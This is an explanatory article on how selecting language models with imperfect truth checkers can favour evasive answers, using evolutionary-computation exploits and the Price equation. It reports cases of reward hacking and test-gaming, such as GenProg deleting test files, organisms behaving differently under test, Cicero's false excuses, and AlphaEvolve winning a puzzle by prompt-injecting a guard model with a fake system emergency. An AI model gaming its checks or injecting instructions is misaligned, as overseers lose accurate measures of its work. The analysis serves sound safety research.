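# What evolutionary computation teaches about selecting AI models with truth checkers

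## What does it mean to select a model for truthfulness?

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that solves problems with a process like selective breeding. A program generates many candidate solutions, scores them, discards the poor ones and replaces them with altered copies of the good ones, round after round. Engineers have used the method for decades to produce robot controllers, circuits and software, and for about as long they have seen it produce candidates that score well but fail at the intended task.

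Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face a version of the same problem. They want models that tell the truth, and to make one they select among answers, versions of the model, and the prompts that steer it. They cannot select on truth itself, because nobody has a complete list of what is true. Instead they use a truth checker, which is any procedure that scores answers for truthfulness or honesty during selection. Checkers make mistakes, and an answer that passes by mistake earns the same reward as one that passes because it is true. Selection may therefore favour whatever the checker lets through rather than truth.

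### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, according to Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and a computer can supply all three. Their small example is a legged robot that has to walk. Suppose that a controller for the robot is a list of twenty numbers, which set how far and how fast each joint swings. The algorithm then runs like this:

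1. Variation: the program fills 100 lists with random numbers. In later rounds it takes copies of existing lists and nudges a few of their numbers up or down.
2. Scoring: a simulator runs each controller and records how far the robot walks before it falls.
3. Selection: the program keeps the 20 controllers that went farthest and deletes the other 80.
4. Inheritance: each survivor gets four copies, which carry over its numbers, and the program goes back to step 1 to nudge the copies.

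Most small changes to a controller make it walk worse. A few lengthen the stride, and because the controllers with those changes leave offspring, later generations tend to walk farther, even though nobody specified how to walk.

The score in step 2 is the fitness function, which determines which candidates leave offspring. The engineer wanted a stable gait and used distance as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that is wanted. A controller that flings the robot forward in one long dive could score higher than one that walks carefully but stumbles on its second step. That would be an exploit, a way to score well on the measure without having the quality it was meant to measure. The algorithm would still be working correctly, because its job is to maximise the score the engineer specified. Researchers have published many examples of such exploits in evolved systems.

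Language models have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train models after the first stage, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and scores worse on new ones by the same measure, whereas a model that exploits a proxy improves its score even on new examples, because the measure was always an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. A developer who tests a model on new questions with the same truth checker may therefore learn nothing about whether the model has found a way to exploit it.

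### Truthfulness and honesty

"Telling the truth" covers two different properties. Truthfulness is about the world: what the model says is true. Honesty is about the model: what it says matches what it itself represents as true. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for AI speech, adds a third property, being undeluded, and defines all of them by what follows from what:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
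- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but a system that lacks either property may not be. A model that represents the Great Wall of China as visible from the Moon, and tells a user so, is honest but wrong. A model that tries to give a false date may give the right one by accident if it has the real date wrong. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements is trivially honest, undeluded and truthful, so a developer also has to reward informative answers.

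Whether a language model has beliefs is disputed, but researchers can use a modest substitute. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The researchers ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms. Separately, they give it a prompt that pressures it to misstate that fact, such as a request to draft a press statement for someone the fact would embarrass. A pressured statement that contradicts the neutral answers counts as a lie, and a neutral answer that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty, if anything, fell (−0.60). Although those models are now old, the result shows that the two properties can move in opposite directions,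 and that a model can score higher on a benchmark of factual questions because it knows more, without being any less willing to lie.

*Truthful AI* objects to selecting for honesty alone, because training can also give a model false beliefs. Suppose that training rewards a model for honesty and also, through some flaw, for a particular false statement. The model can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement, and even a perfect lie detector would then pass it.

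### Kinds of truth checker

Activation-based lie detectors are usually simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) took activations from a model's middle layer at the last word of an answer and fitted a logistic regression to separate truthful answers from deceptive ones. The key measure for any detector is its true positive rate, the share of actual lies that it flags. Engineers can raise this rate by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but that also produces more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 35% of lies with no false alarms, and 99.8% with a false alarm rate of 25%.

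The accuracy of these detectors is less certain than some published figures suggest. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-ran a well-known detector with a published true positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. After correcting an error in how the released code set the threshold, they got 73.2%. They then tested four detectors. On models that lie because a prompt tells them to, the three detectors that use activations or the probabilities of the model's answers had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On 13 models that the team had trained to lie, the same three scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, a language model that reads the written reasoning of the model being tested, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the team had used that same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

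Fact-checking programs compare a model's answers with evidence, without examining the model's internals. Two common ones, FactScore and VeriScore, use a language model to split a long answer into small claims, look up documents for each claim, and use a language model to judge whether the documents support it. The score is the share of claims that the documents support. It is meant to measure truthfulness and does not measure honesty.

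Human and model judges read an answer and give a verdict. They are flexible, and they reward what looks right to them. Cundy and Gleave found that a GPT-4o judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time on whether an answer was deceptive, even though the judge had the relevant facts.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA, the best-known benchmark for truthfulness, collects questions that invite common misconceptions. In its current form, the model must choose between one true and one false answer to each question.

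### Where selection occurs in making a language model

A language model first learns to predict text. In a series of later stages, developers favor some outputs over others, and they can use a truth checker to make that choice at any stage.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a program scores it, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) makes high-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO, a widely used variant, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. This resembles selection in a generation of robot controllers, except that the winning answers change one set of weights instead of being copied.

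Preference training takes a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

The simplest form of selection is to sample n answers from a model, score them, and keep the one with the highest score. Developers can do this when the model is used, which leaves its weights unchanged, or they can train the model on the answers they keep.

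A single checker can serve at all of these points. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore in three ways. First, they had a model write 10 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest share of supported claims. Then, from further sets of 10, they built about 3,700 preference pairs. The answers in each pair had clearly different factual scores but similar lengths. More factual answers tend to be shorter, so the model would otherwise learn to be brief. Finally, they made VeriScore part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The original program took about two minutes per answer, so they built a version that took less than five seconds.

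Selection also happens on a larger scale. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and compare them on benchmarks to decide which to keep. Other developers leave the weights unchanged and use a program that rewrites the prompt, or the code that lets the model act as an agent, then scores each version and keeps the best. This is an evolutionary algorithm in the full sense, as are evolution strategies, a family of methods that add random noise to the weights themselves.

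What a checker ends up selecting depends partly on whether training is on-policy or off-policy. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced, and off-policy when it learns from answers from another source, such as a fixed dataset. (Lambert notes that people who work on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from an earlier version of the same model.) A model that trains on-policy can produce a kind of answer that no one put in any dataset, and if the checker passes it, the reward makes that kind of answer more common.

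The other term is the KL penalty, which penalises a model for giving outputs unlike those of a reference model, normally the version from before this stage of training. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the program estimates the divergence from sampled answers, taking the logarithm of the new model's probability for an answer minus the logarithm of the reference model's. If the new model gives some answer half the time and the reference model gave it 1% of the time, that answer contributes log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, times β. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference model whether or not that model's answers are true, so its value depends on how good the reference model was.

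### Two models with the same score

Suppose a developer asks two models to summarise a story in which Mike turns violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she then goes out with John. The first model keeps the events in that order. The second writes that Amy went out with John, that Mike turned violent, and that the two broke up. A fact-checking program splits each summary into three claims, one for each event. The story supports every claim, so both summaries get full marks. But the second summary shifts the blame to Amy by changing the order of events, which the program does not check.

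The example follows one from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025). The researchers took 1,303 accurate summaries of novels and television episodes, had a language model list the events in each, shuffled the events and had the model write them up as a smooth narrative. Then they measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a shuffled one. Guessing would give 50%. FactScore, which checks claims one at a time, did so 50.45% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, the model FactScore was running on, did so 64.23% of the time when it judged each summary whole. Newer models would probably do better at judging whole summaries. The claim-by-claim method fails because of its design, so a better model inside it would not obviously help.

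An evasion is a misleading answer that the checker passes, whether or not the model intended to mislead. The second model may have mixed up the order, or training may have favoured slanted stories because readers liked them and the checker passed them. The score is the same either way, and a developer who selects on it will keep both models.

Telling them apart requires observing a case in which being truthful and passing the check lead to different answers. A second checker that misses different errors can provide one. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also compares the order of events, and it beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. Neutral questions of the kind Ren and colleagues use could show whether the second model gets the order right when nothing is at stake. If it does, that would suggest dishonesty rather than confusion. The difference may also appear only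 in deployment. The undated forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that models that behave identically in training can behave very differently in deployment, depending on what was driving their behaviour.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a classifier to six stylistic features of TruthfulQA answers, including length, the number of negations and the amount of hedging. It picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Some link between style and truth is expected, since the right answer to a question about a popular myth is often "No". But a developer who looked only at the score could mistake sensitivity to style for knowledge. The team then had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the true answer had the style of a false one and vice versa, and checked the pairs against written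 sources. The classifier got every pair wrong.

They also trained pairs of classifiers on the internal representations of ordinary language models, one on all of TruthfulQA and one on a subset with most of the stylistic giveaways removed. With Llama-3.2-3B, the two scored 63.4% and 61.1% on naturally written questions, a difference well within chance. On the pairs with reversed style they scored 26.7% and 45.0%, which revealed a difference that the ordinary questions had not. Even the second classifier probably relied partly on style, since 45% is below the 50% expected from guessing. The test worked because the team knew which six features to reverse, and it would have missed a giveaway that nobody had thought of.

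## How have evolved systems exploited the measures that selected them?

Exploits in evolved systems are often easier to recognise than a slanted summary of a story, because anyone watching can see that a robot has fallen over instead of walking. For their 2020 collection, Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures for accounts of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, listing the people who submitted them as co-authors.

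The anecdotes fall into four groups. In one, the fitness function did not measure what the researcher wanted, and in another, the evolved candidates took advantage of bugs in software or hardware. The other two groups contain legitimate solutions that nobody expected and results that resemble those of biological evolution, so not all 32 anecdotes are exploits. One of the legitimate solutions involves something close to lying. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that carried blue lights and had to find food and avoid poison. When some robots came to treat a blue light as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison.

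### Exploits and their repairs

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored each one by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and stiff, and got high scores by falling over. Some also somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

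Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, which got about 7 cm off the ground, but also tall towers that never moved and scored well because their centre of gravity was already high. Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures then scored almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, high into the air. The new score prevented the first exploit but allowed this one, and the change would have looked like a success from the scores alone.

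GenProg fixes faulty software by evolving changes to its code. Its fitness function is the number of tests that the changed code passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were still broken suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the text files, and without them the test gave every program full marks. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. In each case the researchers corrected the fitness function or banned the behaviour,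 and eventually got working repairs.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. They presented each network with a series of items and rewarded or punished it for eating them. They changed which items were edible in every generation, so that a network could not inherit the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score well by eating every other item. The exploit stopped working when the researchers put the items in random order.

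Charles Ofria's case took longer to solve. He worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete with one another. Organisms that performed certain computational tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. To study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, Ofria had to keep out mutations that sped up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

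Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They passed the test and then replicated faster than their parents outside it. Ofria responded by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones, so that organisms could not recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but the rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only part of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could then replicate faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and, during the run, deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

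William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. Their fitness function was a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at a single point, an impossible arrangement that had a very low energy under the model. The physicists changed the model to forbid it, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

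### What failed, and which truth checkers could fail the same way

The software in Sims's and Krcah's experiments and in the sorting tests worked correctly, but it used the wrong measure. The towers really did move fast, and the empty list really had nothing out of order. Fact-checking programs have the same weakness when they score the share of claims that documents support, because an answer with a single safe claim, the closest equivalent to an empty list, gets full marks. Chen and colleagues matched the lengths of the answers in their preference pairs for this reason. Human and model judges also have this weakness, as does even a perfect lie detector, which would pass a sincere mistake.

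The physicists chose a sensible measure, low energy, but their simulator gave wrong energies for arrangements that nobody had expected it to handle. Robert Feldt had a similar experience in 1997, when he evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. His simulator gave better scores to landings that put less force on the aircraft and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They worked by producing forces so large that the number no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero. GenProg's deleted files are a similar case, since matching the correct output was a reasonable measure but the code that made the comparison failed.

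Truth checkers are also software, and many contain models fitted to data. An activation-based lie detector is trained on a set of truthful and deceptive answers. Training an AI model may produce activations unlike any in that set, and the detector's judgments of them could be as wrong as the energies calculated for the overlapping atoms. A fact-checking program can fail in more ways, by splitting an answer into the wrong claims, retrieving the wrong documents, or misjudging whether a document supports a claim.

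The networks in the food and poison experiments and Ofria's organisms both exploited a regularity in their tests. The networks used the order of the items, and the organisms used the fixed inputs. Benchmarks are the checkers most vulnerable to this, because their questions are fixed and the people who write them leave patterns without noticing. Namjoo and colleagues found such a pattern in TruthfulQA when their classifier picked out true answers by style. Lie detectors and judges are also vulnerable if developers build or test them on a narrow range of prompts.

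Ofria's organisms also show a danger in checking only a sample of a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a misleading answer to a fraction p of questions, and a developer checks n of its answers with a checker that never errs. The model passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten checks, a model that misleads half the time passes about once in a thousand attempts, while one that misleads on one question in twenty passes 60% of the time.

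### Exploits since 2020

Lehman and Clune also worked on a sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which extends the collection to the rest of machine learning. It presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented accounts from the researchers involved. The paper concentrates on behaviour that surprised people who were studying something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. Like the first collection, it includes successes as well as exploits. It sorts the exploits by whether the flaw was in the reward or the environment, but describes the boundary as fuzzy.

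In a 2017 case, people were the checkers. Researchers training a robot hand to grasp objects showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which clip came closer to the goal, and used the choices to work out a reward. The camera showed the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Even careful evaluators could be fooled, because a real grasp and a false one could look the same from that angle. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. This was reinforcement learning, not evolution, but the agent improved in the same way, by repeating whatever people judged favorably.

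Meta built Cicero in 2022 to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, and trained it not to send messages that misstated its plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, recalls that when honesty about its plans would have hurt its position, a filter rejected every honest message it drafted as bad strategy, so Cicero sent nothing. In the next round it would often apologise and tell the other player that it had not seen their message in time. Zijlstra suspects that it picked this up from human players, who often say the same after a silence. The other player would often forgive the move and keep cooperating. The excuse was false, but the rule covered only statements about plans, and the excuse was about the past. This is one person's recollection, without a count of how often it happened, but it illustrates how a model can satisfy a check on one kind of statement and mislead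 people with another.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a case in which false comments in code misled a model judge. ACES uses one language model to write programming puzzles and a second, the judge, to label the skills each puzzle requires. It files the puzzles in an archive by their labels and tries to fill every combination of skills. In one experiment that began with only three puzzles, the first model began adding a comment at the top of its code that claimed the puzzle needed advanced skills, although the code underneath was simple and unrelated. The judge copied the skills from the comment into its labels, and most of the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the judge only the code. The fix was possible because the claims could be separated from the code they described. A judge of truthfulness often has only the claims, unless it can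 look up evidence.

A case from the computer game NetHack suggests that a flaw in a measure can go unnoticed until a stronger search finds it. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in a dungeon full of monsters. The scoring program checked whether an Oracle symbol was next to the player. An agent trained with a new method succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time. It stayed on the first level, ate a mould that causes hallucinations, and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspect that the new method, which rewarded whatever a language model rated as progress, explored the game more thoroughly. Similarly, a truth checker that one model has failed to exploit may be exploited by a more capable one.

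The sequel also covers a search for harmful prompts that fooled the classifier scoring them, and a Pokémon-playing agent that collected rewards for novelty by watching animated flowers. Its closest parallel to Ofria's organisms is Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic tested in 2024. To measure its recall, researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a large set of unrelated documents. The model found the sentence and remarked that someone might have put it there to test its attention. Like the organisms, the model responded to signs of a test, but unlike them it did not change its behavior to exploit the test.

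### Language models inside evolutionary algorithms

In newer evolutionary systems, language models write the mutations. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of computer programs, asks a language model to rewrite the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user supplies. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. The researchers also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in how they had set up a problem. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition at finitely many points when it had to hold at infinitely many. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only certain points, a function that dips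 below zero between them can still pass.

Evolved programs also exploited cheap language models that served as part of the evaluator. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve had to evolve a program to identify a hidden mathematical function. The program could pay to ask simple questions of a language model that knew the function and had instructions never to reveal it. With the right wording, a question could get the model to reveal the formula in its discussion, and the best programs became those that did this fastest. The researchers stopped the leak by restricting the model to yes-or-no answers. It still gave many wrong answers, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped, although they beat programs that could not ask questions.

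The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies, and one whose honesty depends on the question. Three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and the program could ask two questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should logically win $110 every time, but they earned an average of $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards could not follow them. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. The language model inside AlphaEvolve then wrote a note proposing to drop the puzzle's logic and use prompt injection, which means writing text that overrides another model's instructions. The final program announced a fake system emergency, ordered the guard to tell the truth, and won $110 every time.

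The guard puzzle was an artificial exercise with weak models, but the order of events matters for truth checkers. AlphaEvolve first found the right answer, but the evaluator marked it down. Further selection then favoured programs that manipulated the evaluator. A truth checker that wrongly rejects some true answers could have the same effect, since an answer written to suit the checker would outscore a plainly worded true answer. These false alarms would waste good answers and also increase the reward for evasion.

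AlphaEvolve also exploited a regularity in its test. Researchers asked it for a method of tiling square grids of any size, but scored the method only on sizes that were perfect squares, such as 16 or 25. It found a program that was optimal for every perfect square but inconsistent for other sizes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes simpler exploits that a Google DeepMind team encountered while building an interface for AlphaEvolve. Some programs got high scores by returning a type of data that the evaluation function was not designed to handle. The team added an assistant that scans each new experiment for known kinds of exploit before the compute-intensive search begins.

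*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of an exploit, down to the line of code. A language model reading a long text stores intermediate results for every word or word fragment in a cache, which can take up a lot of memory. The researchers evolved programs to decide which entries to keep, and scored each program by how well a language model did on a benchmark of long texts after the program had discarded most of the cache.

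In one set of four runs, two reported scores of 95.6, the same as with the full cache. Both winning programs ranked the entries correctly but left out the last step, which was to keep only the top of the ranking. They returned every entry, and the evaluator did not check how many came back. The researchers restored the missing step, which is five characters long, and retested both programs with 88% of the cache removed. The programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the project's best policy scored 84.6 in that test. The evaluator now classes any program that keeps the wrong number of entries as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

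A longer run had produced a good program, with a score of 90.7, by round 1,073. In round 1,264, another program scored 95.6 and replaced it as the best. The new program had lost the same five characters, this time from a part of the file that a comment marked as off limits, though the evolution software did not enforce that restriction. The researchers discarded it and reported the earlier program. Unlike the manipulation in the guard puzzle, which the language model had described in its notes, this change could have been accidental, but selection kept it because the score was higher.

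### What anecdotes can establish

We can't tell from these stories how often evolved systems exploit their measures. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and picked from the ones they received, and nobody counted the ordinary runs. They write that a gap between the intended measure and the actual one is probably the most common way evolution surprises researchers, but this compares kinds of surprise and doesn't give a share of all runs. They suggest surveying researchers, though a survey would still depend on what people chose to report. The cache experiments do provide a count, two runs out of four, but both failures came from the same missing check, so we can't infer much from it about other evaluators.

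Many exploits also never reach the literature, because researchers usually fix an exploit, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Exploits that nobody noticed cannot appear in any collection either. The stories overrepresent strange results but also leave out an unknown number of hidden ones, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

More hopefully, many of these exploits seem to have been a normal stage of engineering, like bugs that turn up in testing. Sims, Ofria, the users of GenProg and the trainers of the robot hand all got past theirs, and several repairs were simple. But Krcah's first repair led to a second exploit, Ofria needed two attempts, and the physicists gave up.

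Every repair also began with someone noticing a problem. Krcah watched his creatures, and the physicists knew that atoms cannot share a point. Sometimes the score itself was suspicious, as with Feldt's aircraft. Suspicion can also be mistaken. When Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution that seemed impossibly short, his team could settle the question by testing every possible case. They expected to find a bug, but the solution was correct every time. Problems with truthfulness are much harder to notice because a false answer may look just like a true one. A developer who could reliably tell them apart by reading would have little need for a truth checker.

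The anecdotes show that exploits can arise without any intent, that experts overlook them, and that they occur with measures as different as a simulated speed and a human verdict. Whether selection would produce exploits of a particular truth checker depends partly on whether they are easier to produce than true answers. Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the researcher wanted, and for Sims's creatures, falling over was much simpler than walking. His creatures had to evolve walking from nothing, while a language model has already learned many facts before anyone selects it for truthfulness. If it has learned the answer to a question, stating that answer may be the easiest way to pass, but if it hasn't, a plausible evasion may be easier to produce than the truth.

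## When does selecting on a score also select for truth?

If a population contains both truthful models and models that evade the checker, selection favours whichever score higher. Biologists have an exact formula for how far one round of selection shifts a trait such as truthfulness. George Price published it in 1970, and Robertson had independently found its central term in 1966, according to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022).

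### The Price equation

Let z = 1 for a truthful model and z = 0 for one that lies, so that the average of z is the share of truthful models. Let w be a model's relative fitness, its score divided by the population's average score. A model with w = 1.2 leaves 20% more offspring than average. The Price equation is then:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The left side, Δz̄, is the change in the share of truthful models from one generation to the next.

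Cov(w, z), the covariance between fitness and truthfulness, measures the effect of selection. If each model is either truthful or not, it equals p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where p is the share of truthful models, and w₁ and w₀ are the average relative fitness of truthful and untruthful models. Selection therefore raises truthfulness only if the population contains both kinds and the truthful models score higher on average. For the same gap in fitness, the effect is smaller when one kind is rare, and is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

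E(wΔz) measures change during transmission, where Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring. If every copy is exact, this term is zero. If mutation makes some offspring of truthful models untruthful, the term is negative and works against selection. The average weights each parent by w because parents with more offspring contribute more to the next generation.

Gardner's *Price's equation made clear* (2020) stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. It also covers only one round of selection. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the equation's most abstract form lacks the information to follow evolution through several rounds. The covariance describes the current population, which selection then changes. A score can therefore favour truth in one generation and lies in a later one, even if the checker stays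 the same.

Price's result also applies outside biology. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, applied it to the theory of genetic algorithms, where the usual explanations had relied on an unstated assumption that high-scoring parents have high-scoring offspring. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends it to methods that adjust a single set of parameters, as most language model training does. In these methods, the slope of the score with respect to the parameters takes the place of differences between individuals in a population.

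### A population with three kinds of model

In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment, an undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a true answer earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1. The undetected lie earned the most because it represented an answer that raters prefer to the truth when they don't notice the deception. If the detector catches a lie with probability t, the lie earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. This is more than a true answer earns only if t is below 1/3.

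Suppose that the detector catches ordinary lies 70% of the time and gives no false alarms. A few models have a heritable style of lying that it catches only 20% of the time. Adding 1 to every reward makes all the scores positive, so that they can serve as numbers of offspring:

| Kind of model | Chance of detection per lie | Average reward | Score | Starting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | none | 1 | 2 | 50% |
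| Ordinary liar | 70% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 49.99% |
| Evasive liar | 20% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.01% |

Each kind leaves offspring in proportion to its score, and every copy is exact. The average score at the start is 1.45, so a truthful model has a relative fitness of 2/1.45, or about 1.38. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.38 − 0.5, or 0.19, and truthfulness rises from 50% to 69% in one generation. Repeating the calculation gives this history:

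| Generation | Truthful | Ordinary liars | Evasive liars | Share of lies caught | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.99% | 0.01% | 70% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.05% | 69% | 1.98 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 31% | 2.00 |
| 30 | 95.5% | almost none | 4.5% | 20% | 2.02 |
| 47 | 48.7% | almost none | 51.3% | 20% | 2.21 |
| 60 | 8.2% | almost none | 91.8% | 20% | 2.37 |

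For ten generations the checker seems to work almost perfectly. At first nearly all the liars are ordinary ones, which score less than half as much as truthful models and so die out quickly. By generation 10, evasive liars make up 78% of the remaining liars, and liars as a group score 2.08, slightly more than truthful models. From then on the covariance is negative. The detector has not changed, but it now catches 31% of lies, down from 70% and below the threshold of 1/3, because the lies it was good at catching have disappeared.

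The average score rises in every generation, even when truthfulness collapses. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that selection guarantees such a rise only when mutation is very rare, and this example has no mutation. A developer who watched only the score would see slow progress after generation 10 and then faster progress. A developer who could measure truthfulness directly, even occasionally, would know to stop in time, since truthfulness is still above 99% at generation 20.

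Improving the detector's average accuracy would not prevent this. If it caught 99% of ordinary lies instead of 70%, truthfulness would rise faster at first, but evasive liars would still overtake truthful models at generation 47, because how fast they gain on truthful models depends only on the two kinds' scores, 2.4 and 2. Raising the detection rate for evasive liars from 20% to 40% would cut their score to 1.8, below the truthful models' 2, and they would die out. A detector's accuracy on a typical sample of lies therefore matters less than its accuracy on the least detectable kind of lie that offspring can inherit.

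Rarity gives only limited protection. If evasive liars began as one model in a million, a hundred times rarer than in the example, they would overtake truthful models at generation 72 instead of 47. (The speed of the whole process also depends on the constant added to the rewards. Adding 10 instead of 1 would delay the crossing to generation 239 without changing which kind wins.)

If no evasive variant ever arises, the ratio of ordinary liars to truthful models falls to 0.45 times its previous value in each generation. Truthful models make up 99.97% of the population by generation 10, and their share continues towards 100%, so a detector that misses 30% of lies is good enough. The outcome also depends on inheritance, because evasive lying could never accumulate if the offspring of evasive liars told ordinary lies.

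Whether a variant arises depends on how much the process explores. With a starting share of 0.01%, most populations of 100 models would begin without any evasive liars. If mutation produces an evasive liar once in a million copies, a run of 60 generations with 100 copies each has about a 0.6% chance of producing one, while a run that makes a million copies has a 63% chance.

### Keeping the best of n answers

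Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers and requires no breeding. But it has a weakness that the three-kinds example avoids by using average scores.

Suppose half of a model's answers are true and half are ordinary lies, again with a 70% chance of detection. Each sample is a true answer with probability 0.5, a detected lie with probability 0.35 or an undetected lie with probability 0.15. An undetected lie scores 2, more than any true answer, so a true answer wins only if the batch contains at least one true answer and no undetected lies. For a batch of n samples, the chance of this is 0.85ⁿ − 0.35ⁿ. It rises from 50% for one sample to 60% for two, then falls to 51% for four, 20% for ten and 4% for twenty.

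This decline occurs even without a rare variant. Ordinary lies score lower than the truth on average, but the best score in a large batch goes to a lie that the detector happened to miss. The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent across samples and that an undetected lie outscores the truth. If undetected lies and true answers scored the same and the program chose among them at random, the share of true answers would rise towards 77% and level off.

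Researchers usually express how strongly best-of-n selects as the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary ones:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking all the answers a model might give by score, from u = 0 (worst) to u = 1 (best). An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's position is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds only about 0.69.

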